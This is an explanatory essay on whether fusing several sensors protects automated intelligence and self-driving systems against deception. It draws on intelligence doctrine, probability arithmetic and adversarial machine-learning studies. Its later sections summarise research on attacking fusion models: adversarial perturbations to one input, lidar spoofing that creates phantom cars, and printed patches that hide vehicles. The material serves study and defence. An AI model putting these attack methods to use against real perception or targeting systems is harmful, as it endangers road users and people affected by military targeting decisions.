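# Whether multi-sensor fusion protects automated analysis against single-source deception

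## What sensor fusion is, and what it means to deceive one source

Sensor fusion is the combination of data from two or more sensors or sources into one estimate or judgement. Self-driving cars use it to find obstacles, and armed forces use it to find targets. For example, an automated system might have to decide whether an armoured unit is at a certain site, using satellite photographs, satellite radar images, intercepted radio traffic and social media posts. None of these is reliable alone. Cloud can hide the ground from the camera. Synthetic aperture radar, the kind used on satellites, works at night and through cloud, but its images are harder to read. The radio traffic may come from a transmitter with no tanks near it, and a post may be a year old. By combining the four, the system should make fewer mistakes than it would with any one of them. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo,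 2013) describes the goal as a lower probability of detection error and higher reliability.

Intelligence doctrine and machine-learning research differ on whether that benefit survives when an adversary deliberately falsifies one of the inputs.

### Disciplines, sensors and modalities

US intelligence agencies group their sources into disciplines by how the information is collected. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* lists six: signals intelligence (from intercepts), imagery intelligence, human intelligence (from people), open-source intelligence (from anything publicly available), measurement and signature intelligence (which identifies objects by their physical characteristics), and geospatial intelligence (which combines imagery with other information about places). All-source analysis draws on every discipline available. The idea of automating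 this work is old. White (1991) already used "all source" to describe a processing system in *Data Fusion Lexicon*, a glossary for US defence engineers.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence classes both photographs and radar images as imagery, so the system in the example has four inputs but only three disciplines. Machine-learning researchers instead count modalities, which are types of model input such as camera images or text, and many would count the photographs and the radar images as two. Their count is probably more useful for studying deception, because a painted dummy that fools a camera may not fool a radar. It is also possible to count too many sources. If forty accounts repeat one post about tanks on the road, the system has only one report. Analysts call this circular reporting.

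Adding sources does not always add opportunities to catch a lie, because it also matters how the sources relate to each other. Castanedo, following an older scheme by Hugh Durrant-Whyte, separates redundant sources, which describe the same target, from complementary ones, which describe different parts of the scene. A photograph and a radar image of the same field are redundant, so if one shows thirty vehicles and the other shows bare ground, something is wrong. A photograph of the field and an intercept from a headquarters twenty kilometres away are complementary. Together they give a fuller picture, but either could be false without contradicting the other.

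### Where the inputs come together

A designer can combine the inputs as raw data, as features that a model extracts from the data, or as finished findings. Papers in quite different fields use some version of this three-way division, including *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) and *Multimodal Alignment and Fusion* (2024), a survey of AI models that take several kinds of input.

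Raw-data fusion merges the measurements before any model interprets them. The system could lay the radar image over the photograph and treat each point on the ground as one pixel with several values, some for visible light and one for the strength of the radar echo. This loses very little information, and a detail too faint to notice in either image alone can still affect the result. But the images have to line up, and *An Improved Entropy-Weighted Topsis Method for Decision-Level Fusion Evaluation System* lists two further limitations, the heavy processing load and the need for data of the same type. The radio traffic and the posts have no pixels, so the system cannot merge them with the images at this stage.

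Feature-level fusion merges the inputs inside one model. Each input first passes through its own encoder, a part of the model that turns the input into a list of numbers. If φ stands for an encoder, the model joins the lists end to end,

F = [φ₁(photograph); φ₂(radar image); φ₃(radio traffic); φ₄(posts)],

and computes its answer from F. Text and images can now take part together, and the model can learn relations between them, for example that a certain rhythm of radio traffic usually goes with a certain arrangement of vehicles. The encoders throw away much of the fine detail. Something else is lost as well, which matters more to anyone worried about deception. According to *EsurvFusion* (2024), a paper on survival prediction, fusion inside a network makes it difficult to study what each input contributed to the decision. An analyst who sees "armoured unit present, 92 per cent" may have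 no easy way to find out that nearly all of it came from the radio traffic.

Late fusion produces a separate finding from each input and then combines the findings. Suppose the photograph model puts the probability of an armoured unit at 20 per cent, the radar model at 30, the radio model at 95 and the model that reads posts at 55. A plain average gives 50 per cent, and a vote with a threshold at one half gives a tie. Either way, the four numbers remain available, and anyone who looks at them can see that the images and the radio traffic disagree. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) lists being able to inspect each finding separately among the advantages of late fusion, together with better tolerance of missing or noisy inputs. Missing and noisy inputs are accidents, so that tolerance need not extend to falsified ones. Late fusion also discards any information that is not included in a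 finding. *G2D* (2025), a paper on training models with several inputs, warns that the method can miss interactions between them. If a faint mark in the photograph and a faint radar echo fall on the same spot, each model may filter out its own signal, and the coincidence is then lost before the findings are combined.

Late fusion also needs a rule for deciding which findings concern the same object. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars, describes a common rule for cars with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The software projects the lidar's detection onto the camera image and treats the two detections as one object if their outlines overlap by more than a set threshold. Matching is harder for a targeting system, since a radio bearing may be accurate only to within a few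 kilometres and a post may name nothing more precise than a village.

The names for these designs vary. "Early fusion" in particular can mean merging raw data or merging features, depending on the writer.

### Deceiving one source, and deceiving several

White's lexicon defines deception as measures that mislead an enemy by manipulating, distorting or falsifying evidence, so that he acts against his own interests. In single-source deception, the adversary falsifies what one source reports while the others remain accurate. The site in the example could be empty while a few radio operators transmit as though a tank battalion had moved in. The lexicon calls this manipulative communications deception, which includes simulating one's own side's traffic. Imitative communications deception means entering the enemy's channels and posing as one of his stations.

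In coordinated deception, the adversary falsifies several sources so that they all support the same false conclusion. Besides the radio operators, the adversary now uses dummy vehicles realistic enough to fool both the camera and the radar, and local accounts that post about the noise of tanks arriving.

The natural defence against a single false source is a consistency check, which tests whether two sources agree as closely as they should if both are accurate. Such a check can reveal more when what one source shows largely determines what the other should show. If a photograph shows thirty tanks, a radar image of the same field taken in the same hour should show them too. There may be no radio traffic, however, because a real unit may be keeping radio silence. An adversary who fakes the tanks but not their radio traffic therefore runs a smaller risk of detection than one who fakes the photograph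 but not the radar image.

In this field, a sensor is called honest if the deceiver does not control its reports, regardless of how well the equipment works. An old radar that misses a third of all vehicles is honest, though noisy. A satellite camera in perfect order is not honest when it photographs a field of dummies, because the deceiver chose what it would report.

### Broken sensors and controlled ones

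Much of the theory of fusion deals with noisy sensors. In the basic model that Abdelkader and colleagues set out, a sensor's reading is g·x + n, where x is the signal from the thing observed, g is the effect of the path between it and the sensor, and n is random noise. The noise is as likely to push the reading up as down, and the model treats successive observations as independent. Under these assumptions, averaging T readings reduces the typical size of the noise from σ to σ/√T, so averaging a hundred readings cuts it to a tenth.

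An adversary who controls a sensor adds another term, a, to each reading and chooses its value. If a is the same in every reading, the average of a hundred readings is still wrong by a, and the system is more confident in that average because averaging has reduced the noise. Abdelkader and colleagues treat "adversarial or Byzantine" participants, who may send any false report they like, as a complication that later research on shared radio spectrum took up.

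If an adversary controls one of the four sources in the example, requiring three to agree gives fair protection against a phantom unit but rather poor protection against a concealed one. Suppose each source is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, and the system declares a unit present when at least three sources report one. If the site is empty and the adversary controls no source, a false alarm requires at least three errors, which has a probability of about 0.4 per cent. If the adversary controls the radio traffic and makes it indicate a unit, two errors among the other three sources are enough, and the probability rises to 2.8 per cent. When a unit is present and the adversary controls no source, the system misses it about 5 per cent of the time. If the adversary keeps one source from reporting the unit, the other three must all be right, and the system misses it 27 per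 cent of the time.

Even these figures make the system look more reliable than it is, because they are based on the assumption that the sources that haven't been deceived fail at random. An adversary, unlike chance, can choose the error that would do the most harm. An adversary who has studied the system can also wait for a week of cloud, when the camera is useless, or learn when the radar satellite passes. Nor do the other sources always fail independently. If the photograph and the radar image both rely on the same faulty map to locate the site, both will be wrong. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it can happen without an adversary.

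One of two techniques that recur in research on deceiving automated systems is the adversarial perturbation, a change to an input that an attacker chooses in order to make a model err. For example, a pattern printed on a sticker, which a person would notice and ignore, can cause a vision model to misread a road sign or overlook a vehicle. The perturbation exploits how the model has learned to interpret images, so it can work even when the camera records the scene correctly.

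Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver mistakes for a genuine one. Khan and colleagues describe attacks that use false laser returns to make a lidar sensor register an obstacle on an empty road, and others that use false satellite navigation signals to make a vehicle miscalculate its position. The measurements from a spoofed sensor are already false before any model interprets them.

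### Automated systems in use in 2026

The best-documented military system of this kind is the US Defense Department's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map-based interface that brings together drone video, synthetic aperture radar, ground-based radar, signals intelligence and documents. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery with a yellow box, and analysts review the labels. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the agency's part of Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and passes its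 detections to several other platforms.

Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly during the war with Iran. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. At about 340 targets a day, analysts probably had little time to compare the sources behind each one, so any checks in the software matter a good deal. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

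The US Army's TITAN, a vehicle-mounted ground station that turns sensor data into recommended targets, entered production in September 2026. Officials said its AI fused geospatial and signals intelligence during an exercise in the Mojave desert the month before (Lawrence, 2026, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). The software can run by itself within set limits, but an analyst approves each target before it goes to the units that fire. Commercial firms offer similar products. Defense One (2025) reported that Sentry, software from the satellite company Maxar, combines high-resolution images with other sources, potentially including radar satellites, and that Maxar was already using parts of it to help US agencies.

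These accounts describe what goes into the systems and what appears on the screen, but give much less detail about the processing in between. CSIS had access to unpublished Palantir documents, and its description of separate detections on a shared map sounds most like late fusion, with the analyst doing much of the combining. But neither CSIS nor the officials whom Harper and Lawrence quote explain what the software does when sources conflict, how much weight each source carries, or how the systems perform against an opponent trying to deceive them. Palantir's documents list six baseline capabilities for Maven, from target management to generative AI. Detecting deception is not one of them, although the list is not presented as complete.

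### Three views

There are three main views on whether fusion protects a system like this against a false source. The first is that it does, because accurate sources will contradict the false one. US joint doctrine leans toward this view. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), intelligence staffs are instructed under that doctrine to counter deception by confirming their analysis with multiple methods. The second view is that one bad input can decide the result, because an attacker can exploit the software that reconciles the sources. The third is that protection depends on how many undeceived sensors are left and whether they could settle the question by themselves.

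The disagreement is partly about software: whether a rule for combining evidence can limit the influence of one false source, whether a false signal that changes slowly enough can take over a position estimate without setting off an alarm, and whether sources remain independent once the same AI model processes all of them. It is also about how much effort deception takes, since corroboration offers little protection if an adversary can easily fool several physical sensors at once or use generative AI to produce matching false evidence. Ships that broadcast false positions provide a test outside the laboratory, because radar and satellite images can show where those ships really were. If an adversary manages to manipulate several channels at once, the three views lead to different conclusions about which sensors to build.

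## The view that corroboration across disciplines defeats deception

The case for corroboration rests mainly on the fact that a real event leaves several kinds of trace. A tank battalion that moves onto a site appears in photographs, reflects radar, transmits by radio and makes noise that people nearby can hear. An adversary who wants to fake a battalion has to fake each of these traces, and any that is missing gives an analyst a reason to doubt the others.

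### US military doctrine

*Joint Intelligence* (2013), or JP 2-0, the central document of US military intelligence doctrine, contains the best-known official statement of the view. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call collection from multiple sources "essential to countering" an adversary's secrecy measures and deception operations. Because an adversary will try to deceive, they warn analysts against "unquestioned trust in a single-source intelligence report". Staff may still pass on such a report when time is short or when they have nothing to support it, but they must tell the reader that it comes from one source.

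The Joint Chiefs present Operation Bodenplatte, the German air attack on Allied airfields in Belgium on 1 January 1945, as a lesson in fusion. The intelligence staff of the US 12th Army Group knew the operation's name from intercepted signals, but not what it involved. Another part of the headquarters had a report on the interrogation of a captured Luftwaffe clerk, who had described a plan to use large numbers of low-flying aircraft. Nobody put the two together, and the Allies lost several hundred aircraft. This is a good argument for sharing files, but it is weak evidence about deception, because neither source was false and the staff needed both to understand the plan.

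The Joint Chiefs replaced the 2013 edition of JP 2-0 on 26 May 2022. Their public web page, *Joint Publications Intelligence Series*, still calls JP 2-0 the keystone document, but the full list of joint publications is on a site that requires a military access card, so the public page doesn't show whether the sentences on deception still stand. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the 2022 edition refers to multiple methods, which is a looser requirement than multiple sources. An analyst could meet it by applying two methods to one planted intercept, without a second source to check it against. But a summary can't show that the Joint Chiefs dropped the stronger wording, so it is safest to treat "essential" as the doctrine of 2013.

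### Jones's argument for many channels

The physicist R. V. Jones, who built up Britain's scientific intelligence during the Second World War, gave a fuller account of why several channels should help in *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters. He compared an intelligence system to a head that learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. One side opens as many channels as it can. The opponent tries to block them, and may also send false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many as possible. Jones recommended adding channels and making each more sophisticated, so that a false signal might fail to match a genuine one in its detail.

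Jones had earlier argued for using as many different physical means of detection as possible in parallel, and gave the example of a naval mine that fires only when it detects magnetic, pressure and acoustic signals together. A ship's steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, its passage changes the water pressure, and its engines and propellers make noise. Minesweepers can imitate the magnetic disturbance and the noise with towed equipment, but the pressure change is very hard to produce without moving a ship-sized hull through the water. Jones remarked that a decoy that produces all three at once is getting very like a ship. Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, called the general principle the Law of Multiple Sensors and traced it to Jones's early practical jokes, in particular telephone hoaxes, where a hoaxer has to counterfeit only a voice.

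Because the mine detonates only when all three signals agree, a real ship can pass over it safely by suppressing just one of them, which is a common weakness of rules that require agreement.

A Cold War case supports Jones's advice to deepen each channel. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, describes underground command posts that the Soviet Union built near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, and disguised as research facilities. The disguise fooled US imagery analysts until a US Air Force group in the early 1980s compared ten years of pictures and noticed anomalies and changes that did not fit. Bruce credits the discovery to imagery and does not mention a second discipline. Keeping the disguise convincing for ten years was much harder for the Soviet builders than making it convincing at first.

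### Jones's Lemma

In the late 1970s the CIA's Office of Research and Development hired consultants to examine methods of deception. According to Bruce, one study drew ten maxims from the experience of deception planners. The 1980 paper *Deception Maxims* named one of them Jones's Lemma. According to the lemma, deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception.

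The second half, which people who favour corroboration tend not to quote, means that agreement between sources can result from a well-resourced lie. In the early 1980s, staff at the US National Security Council noticed that Soviet propaganda aimed at Western academics and journalists was promoting the same themes that appeared in secret US intelligence reports. Both described a more benign Soviet Union. An analyst counting sources would have taken the match between open and clandestine reporting as confirmation, but the staff suspected that the KGB was supplying both. Bruce, who worked on deception at the CIA in those years, does not say that anyone proved this.

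### What independent reports are worth

Probability theory gives the argument for corroboration a precise form. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an armoured unit is at a site. The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, L, which is the probability of getting that report if the unit is there divided by the probability of getting it if the unit is not:

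new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃.

Independent sources that are weak individually can provide strong evidence together. Suppose each of three sources reports a unit half the time when one is present and a tenth of the time when none is. A positive report is then five times as likely if the unit is there. If the odds that a unit is present start at 0.25, a probability of 20 per cent, one positive report raises them to 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, or 56 per cent. Three independent positive reports raise them to 0.25 × 125 = 31.25, or 97 per cent.

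The same arithmetic shows how accurate sources counteract a false one. Suppose the site is empty and the adversary fakes the radio traffic, while the camera and the radar correctly show nothing. A source that would detect a real unit only half the time has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, when it reports nothing. Two such negative reports reduce the probability from 56 to 28 per cent. The false report has lost most of its effect, but the analyst still considers a unit more likely than before any of the reports arrived. If the sensors instead detect a real unit 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 18 per cent of the time, a positive report still multiplies the odds by five, but a negative one has a ratio of 0.12. Two negative reports then reduce the probability to below 2 per cent. Corroboration defeats the deception in this case because the camera and radar would almost certainly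 have detected a real unit.

An adversary can therefore weaken the honest sources without falsifying them. Intelligence officers call this denial, which Bruce defines as degrading an opponent's collection rather than deceiving it. If cloud covers the site and something blocks the radar, both sensors will show nothing whether or not a unit is there. Their ratio is then one, and the fake radio traffic brings the analyst's estimate back to 56 per cent.

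If the adversary controls all three sources, the analyst calculates a 97 per cent probability that a unit is present in an empty field. The formula can allow for this possibility, but doing so can greatly weaken the conclusion. The probability of three independent false alarms at an empty site is one in a thousand. Suppose the analyst also believes that, if the site is empty, there is a 1 per cent chance that an adversary is making all three sources report a unit. Such a deception is ten times as likely as three independent false alarms, and allowing for it reduces the probability of a real unit from 97 to 74 per cent. If the chance of deception is 5 per cent, the probability of a real unit falls to 38 per cent. The strength of three agreeing reports thus depends heavily on how hard it is to control three sources at once, which the analyst cannot determine by adding up reports.

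An analyst can also be too suspicious. If the analyst puts the chance of a coordinated deception at one half, three agreeing reports reduce the probability of a real unit from 20 per cent to 6 per cent. Something like this happened at the CIA under James Angleton, its counterintelligence chief from 1954 to 1974. Bruce attributes the excesses of those years, including suspicions about the defector Yuri Nosenko that lasted about a decade, to an exaggerated picture of all-pervasive Soviet deception.

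Jones met a milder form of the same doubt. In December 1943, after the British had established that the V-1 flying bomb existed and how it performed, the American chiefs of staff wondered whether the evidence was a German trick to divert effort from the Normandy landings. They sent the mathematician H. P. Robertson to examine it in detail, and Jones recalled that he was convinced within an hour. The Americans needed to know where the evidence came from, and another report agreeing with the others would probably not have helped them.

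### Circular reporting

The figure of 97 per cent also assumes that the three reports are independent. Suppose instead that all three come from one villager who claimed to have seen tanks. A journalist quoted the villager, and an allied intelligence service summarised the article. Once the villager has spoken, the article and the summary are equally likely to appear whether or not the tanks exist, so each has a likelihood ratio of one. The odds therefore stay at 1.25, a probability of 56 per cent, but an analyst who counts three independent sources would reach 97 per cent.

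Circular reporting doesn't require an adversary, but it is very useful to one. A deceiver can plant a single false report and let the target's own reporting system copy it. The copies then look like several sources in agreement, although they all come from one.

More data makes the problem worse. Zena Wood, editor of the 2026 compendium from DGI, a defence conference on geospatial intelligence, warns in its opening that the rapid growth in sources increases both duplication and the risk of circular reporting (DGI, 2026). In the same volume, Michael Mattarock of Carnegie Mellon University suggests attaching a record of origin to data, including its source type and any known overlap with other data sets, so that a fusion system can recognise repeats. Mattarock notes that no single classifier yet detects circular reporting across text, images and geographic data. Labelled examples are also more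 common for text than for images. Precise locations help to identify duplicates in intelligence data, but open-source posts often lack them. A record of origin must also go back far enough to reveal a shared source. If the villager's name never enters the system, the article and the summary may look like separate sources.

Dependence can also be partial, which makes it harder to notice. Jones described how an intercepted German message went from radio operators to codebreakers, then to experts who corrected errors, and then to a unit at Bletchley Park that compared it with "any parallel information" before sending it on. By the time a text reached Jones, material from another channel could already have influenced how people interpreted it. Jones also warned against telling sources too much about what one knows, because they may unconsciously colour their later reports to fit.

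Even a modest influence of this kind matters. Suppose that once the first source has reported a unit, each of the other two becomes more likely to report one, doing so 60 per cent of the time if the unit is there and 30 per cent of the time if it is not. Their likelihood ratios each fall from five to two, the odds become 0.25 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 5, and the probability that the unit is there is 83 per cent. Although no source has copied another, the chance of error is 17 per cent, while the analyst believes it is 3 per cent.

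### Heuer's objection

Even an honest, independent channel protects an analyst only if the analyst believes it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) that analysts often don't. He drew on experiments in psychology to explain why deceptions that reinforce what the target already expects "seldom fail". People notice what they expect to see and fit new information into the picture they already have. Deception planners worry that a leak or a channel outside their control will expose them, but Heuer thought that people's ability to explain away contradictory evidence is usually more than enough to protect the plan.

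Heuer's most extreme example comes from the British wartime operation that turned German agents and later helped to mislead Germany about the Normandy landings. British intelligence wanted to discredit one of the agents it controlled so that the others would look more trustworthy. It had the agent behave more and more suspiciously, but the Germans refused to believe that the agent was disloyal, even though the signs were accurate and became blatant.

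Suppose an analyst already thinks it 80 per cent likely that a unit is at the site and then receives the fake radio traffic, while two good sensors show nothing. In the likelihood calculation, the probability falls to 23 per cent if the analyst gives the sensors full weight. If the analyst mistakenly decides that the camera photographed the wrong field and that the radar was faulty, it rises to 95 per cent, the same as if the radio traffic were the only new evidence.

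Heuer also thought that evidence is easier to dismiss because it arrives a little at a time. A US review of the intelligence failure before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not examined the accumulated evidence. No single item was enough to change their minds. If ten reports each multiply the odds of a hypothesis by 0.8, each one has a small effect, but together they cut the odds to about a tenth of their starting value.

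Heuer acknowledged that most of his evidence came from laboratories, and it is difficult to prove that a particular bias caused a particular failure. But practitioners recognised the problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call multiple sources essential, but in the same publication they warn that analysts are tempted to fit information into existing beliefs and discard what does not fit. Jones describes how British chemical warfare experts at Porton Down dismissed accurate reports that Germany had nerve gas, probably because they did not know the materials. Heuer concluded that better collection and greater alertness to deception are often insufficient. He recommended techniques to help analysts weigh evidence and, in some circumstances, a separate staff to look for deception.

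### Whether automation removes the weakness

Software that applies the likelihood formula avoids several of the failings Heuer describes. It gives the same result whatever order the reports arrive in. Small contradictions from last week still count, and concern for reputation does not bias the results after a judgement is published. This is an improvement for the problem of 1973, where the evidence arrived in pieces.

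But somebody has to supply the starting probability and the likelihood ratios, and expectations can influence those values. If designers assume that an enemy would never move tanks without radio traffic, the software will discount every photograph of tanks under radio silence. Learning the values from past data may only hide such assumptions. Before the discovery at Chekhov and Sharapovo, a model trained on analysts' labels would have learned to classify those command posts as research facilities and repeated the mistake at every similar site.

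Some methods for handling unreliable sources could reproduce the habit of dismissing the one that disagrees. In DGI's compendium, Mattarock proposes that a system which trains a shared model on data held in several places should weight each contributor based partly on "historical reliability or statistical consistency". This makes sense for a faulty sensor, but if an adversary controls three sources out of four, the honest one is the least consistent with the others and might lose most of its weight. Past reliability has a similar flaw, because an adversary can supply accurate information through a controlled source for months before using it to lie. A rule that trusts the majority needs an honest majority, and how many honest sensors a system needs is a separate mathematical question.

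In most military systems now in use, a person also reviews the result. Heuer thought that pressure for early answers made analysts rely more on their preconceptions, and the decision-makers he described wanted an interpretation within two or three days. Analysts using Maven during the war with Iran probably had far less time. If a radar detection contradicts what they expect, they can blame the sensor or the source, as analysts always could, and now also the software.

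## The view that a fused system can be fooled through one input

Accurate sources can expose a false one only if the system checks it against them, and many fused systems do not do this. They turn each input into numbers, multiply the numbers by weights learned in training, and add up the results. An adversary who controls one input controls one part of that sum, and the other parts do not change in response.

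### One input in a weighted sum

Suppose a system gives each of its four sources a score, positive if the source points to an armoured unit and negative if it points to an empty site. It weights them equally,

S = 0.25 × photograph + 0.25 × radar + 0.25 × radio + 0.25 × posts,

and reports a unit if S is above zero. The photograph and the radar image score −2 each, the radio traffic +1 and the posts 0, so S is −0.75 and the system correctly reports nothing. If an adversary raises the radio score by d, S rises by 0.25d, whatever the other scores are. Any d above 3 produces a phantom unit. With two more honest sources that also score −2, and equal weights for all six, the adversary would need a d above 7. Extra sources make the lie more expensive, but a large enough lie still works.

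Capping each source's score limits how far one source can move the fused result. In a plain average of four probabilities, for example, one source can move the result by at most 25 percentage points. The features inside a neural network usually have no such cap.

Engineers often expect overlap between sensors to make up for a fault in one of them. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, examined this expectation with a simple model of two sensors. The quantity to predict is

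y = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃,

where only the first sensor measures z₁, only the second measures z₂, and both measure z₃. A fused model gives z₃ a weight of g₁ as the first sensor reports it and g₂ as the second does. It predicts y perfectly on clean data as long as g₁ + g₂ = c₃. If c₃ is 10, a split of 5 and 5 is exactly as accurate as a split of 9 and 1. But under the uneven split, an error of 2 in the first sensor's reading of z₃ moves the output by 18, and the same error in the second sensor's reading moves it by only 2. A designer who tests the model only on clean data has no way to tell the two apart. Nor can any split remove the problem, because at least one sensor must carry a weight of 5 or more.

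Kim and Ghosh proposed training a model to minimise its worst error when noise affects one sensor at a time. In the linear case, noise of variance σ² in sensor i causes an expected squared error of σ²(cᵢ² + gᵢ²). If c₁ is 1, c₂ is 3 and c₃ is 10, the best split is g₁ = 5.4 and g₂ = 4.6, which modestly lowers the worst error, from 34σ² under an even split to about 30σ². The method helped more with AVOD, a real detector that finds cars using a camera and a lidar. On the easiest cases, AVOD's average precision (a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections) fell from 76 to 47 when noise affected whichever sensor lowered the score more. The training raised the score under noise to 72 and left the score on clean data almost unchanged. On moderately difficult cases, it raised the score under noise from 42 to 62 but lowered the score on clean data from 73 to 67.

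Random noise is a mild test, however, because independent errors mostly cancel. Suppose a sensor supplies 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Random errors of typical size ε move the output by about √10,000 × 0.01 × ε = ε. An adversary who knows the weights can push every feature by ε in the harmful direction and move the output by 100ε. Kim and Ghosh derived the general rule that the adversary's shift equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, but their experiments used only random corruption.

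### How a false feature spreads

Real networks have many layers, and a change in one feature can reach all the features in the next layer. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, work through a small example with two camera features, a₁ and a₂, and three lidar features, b₁ to b₃. The fusion layer computes three new features, each a weighted sum of all five:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃.

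If an adversary changes a₁ by Δ, each cᵢ changes by wᵢ₁Δ. The lidar features are still correct, but the next layer receives only the three c's, which are all now partly wrong, and it cannot compare them with the original lidar features.

The harm from changing a₁ depends on the weights. If the model never uses a₁, changing it has no effect. Real networks also apply nonlinear steps between layers, which can suppress a small shift or let a large one through. The example therefore shows that an attack through one input is possible, but only experiments can show how well it works.

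### Three inputs, one of them false

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested models with three inputs on three tasks. One model named the action in a kitchen video from still frames, motion and sound. Another found cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image and two depth maps, one from lidar and one from a pair of cameras. The third judged the sentiment of spoken film reviews from the speaker's words, voice and face. In each test, the researchers applied an adversarial perturbation to only one input. The changes were small, shifting each pixel by at most 8 or 16 levels out of 256 and replacing one word per sentence in the text.

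The results below are for models that concatenate the features. The ranges cover attacks on each of the three inputs, one at a time.

| Task | No attack | One input attacked | Model given only the two honest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the action (% correct) | 30.2 | 0.0 | 21.9–25.6 |
| Finding cars (average precision) | 93.5 | 1.6–14.3 | 90.4–93.2 |
| Positive or negative review (% correct) | 79.8 | 39.5–56.9 | 69.8–78.6 |

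The most important results are in the last column. The two unattacked inputs contained nearly enough information to do each task, but the fused model still failed. On actions and road objects, the attacked models did little better than a model with a single input under the same attack, so the two extra inputs gave almost no protection. When the words of a review were attacked, the model did worse than a coin toss.

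Keeping the inputs separate for longer did not help much. Yang and colleagues also tested a form of late fusion, in which they trained a model for each of the three inputs and averaged the models' raw scores. This design also classified no actions correctly under attack, probably because raw scores, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

Making the system reach one particular false conclusion is harder than simply making it wrong. When the researchers aimed each attack at the verb and noun from another randomly chosen clip, the kitchen models still got the verb right 16 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent when the attacks only had to cause an error. This matters for intelligence, where a deceiver usually wants to create a specific false belief.

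### A lie that the other sensor cannot check

Spoofing can exploit differences in what sensors measure. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add up to 200 false points to a lidar's measurements but cannot interfere with the camera and knows nothing about the software.

Their first result supports the case for corroboration. When they placed false points without regard to the camera image, the attack generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three of the four fusion models they tested. The fourth, EPNET, was easier to fool, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

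The researchers then placed the false lidar points in line with a real car, either in front of it or behind it. A single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance, so the car's outline in the image was consistent with the false points. In one case, 20 false points led the model to locate a car about seven metres behind its true position, despite 238 genuine points. They simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven models, three that used lidar alone and four that used fusion. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of point count and distance produced a phantom car. This is a generous measure of success, since an attacker on the road could not try every combination and keep the best. But the attack did not need much precision, as a random cluster of points worked about as well as a careful copy of a car's shape.

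Defences based on consistency did badly. CARLO, which looks for laser points that appear to pass through a solid object, missed at least 92 per cent of the attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run another defence, LIFE, which compares the lidar points with the camera image directly. They argued from its design that it must fail, because it makes the comparison in the flat plane of the image, where the false points agree with the real car.

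Most self-driving systems also check detections over time, so an object that appears for one frame has little effect. In a simulated test, the researchers made a phantom car accelerate toward the vehicle over two seconds. The tracking software accepted eight of the ten false detections and predicted a collision. They also ran the attack on recorded sensor data through Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which braked to a stop in the middle of its lane. With real laser equipment, they showed only that they could place and move the points while the spoofing device and the victim's lidar stood still, and hitting the lidar of a moving car is harder.

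Agreement between two sensors is evidence only about what both of them measure. The camera and the lidar both measure direction, but only the lidar measures distance. The attack falsified the distance, which the camera could not check.

### Attacks through the less important sensor

An attack through one sensor can defeat a fused model even when the model relies mostly on another. Cheng and colleagues tested six models that detect objects using cameras and lidar, and could defeat all six with a printed adversarial patch photographed by the cameras. The models rely mostly on lidar. A version of one of them, BEVFusion-PKU, scored 0.649 with lidar alone, 0.227 with cameras alone and 0.679 with both. Random noise in the images also did less damage than random noise in the lidar data.

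The researchers used two kinds of patch. One kind, placed on a vehicle, reduced the average confidence of the six fused models that the vehicle was there from 0.728 to 0.156. The researchers counted a detection only if its score was at least 0.3, so the vehicle in effect disappeared, although the lidar still measured it correctly. Other objects in the scene were unaffected. The lidar gave some protection, since the score fell by 79 per cent in the fused models and by 90 per cent in a model that used only cameras.

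The effects of a patch on the road varied much more between models. It reduced the average precision of BEVFusion-PKU across all types of object from 0.824 to 0.353, and that of the related BEVFusion-MIT from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four models changed by less than 2 per cent. The researchers traced the difference to the part of each network that first processes images. The two vulnerable models used a transformer, which relates every part of an image to distant parts, so a patch on the road could affect the detection of a pedestrian several metres away. Most of the resistant models used an older design that combines only neighbouring pixels at each step. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with the older design, it became sensitive mostly to changes on the objects themselves. A designer can therefore reduce how far a false input's effect spreads without adding a sensor, though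 a patch on the object itself would still work.

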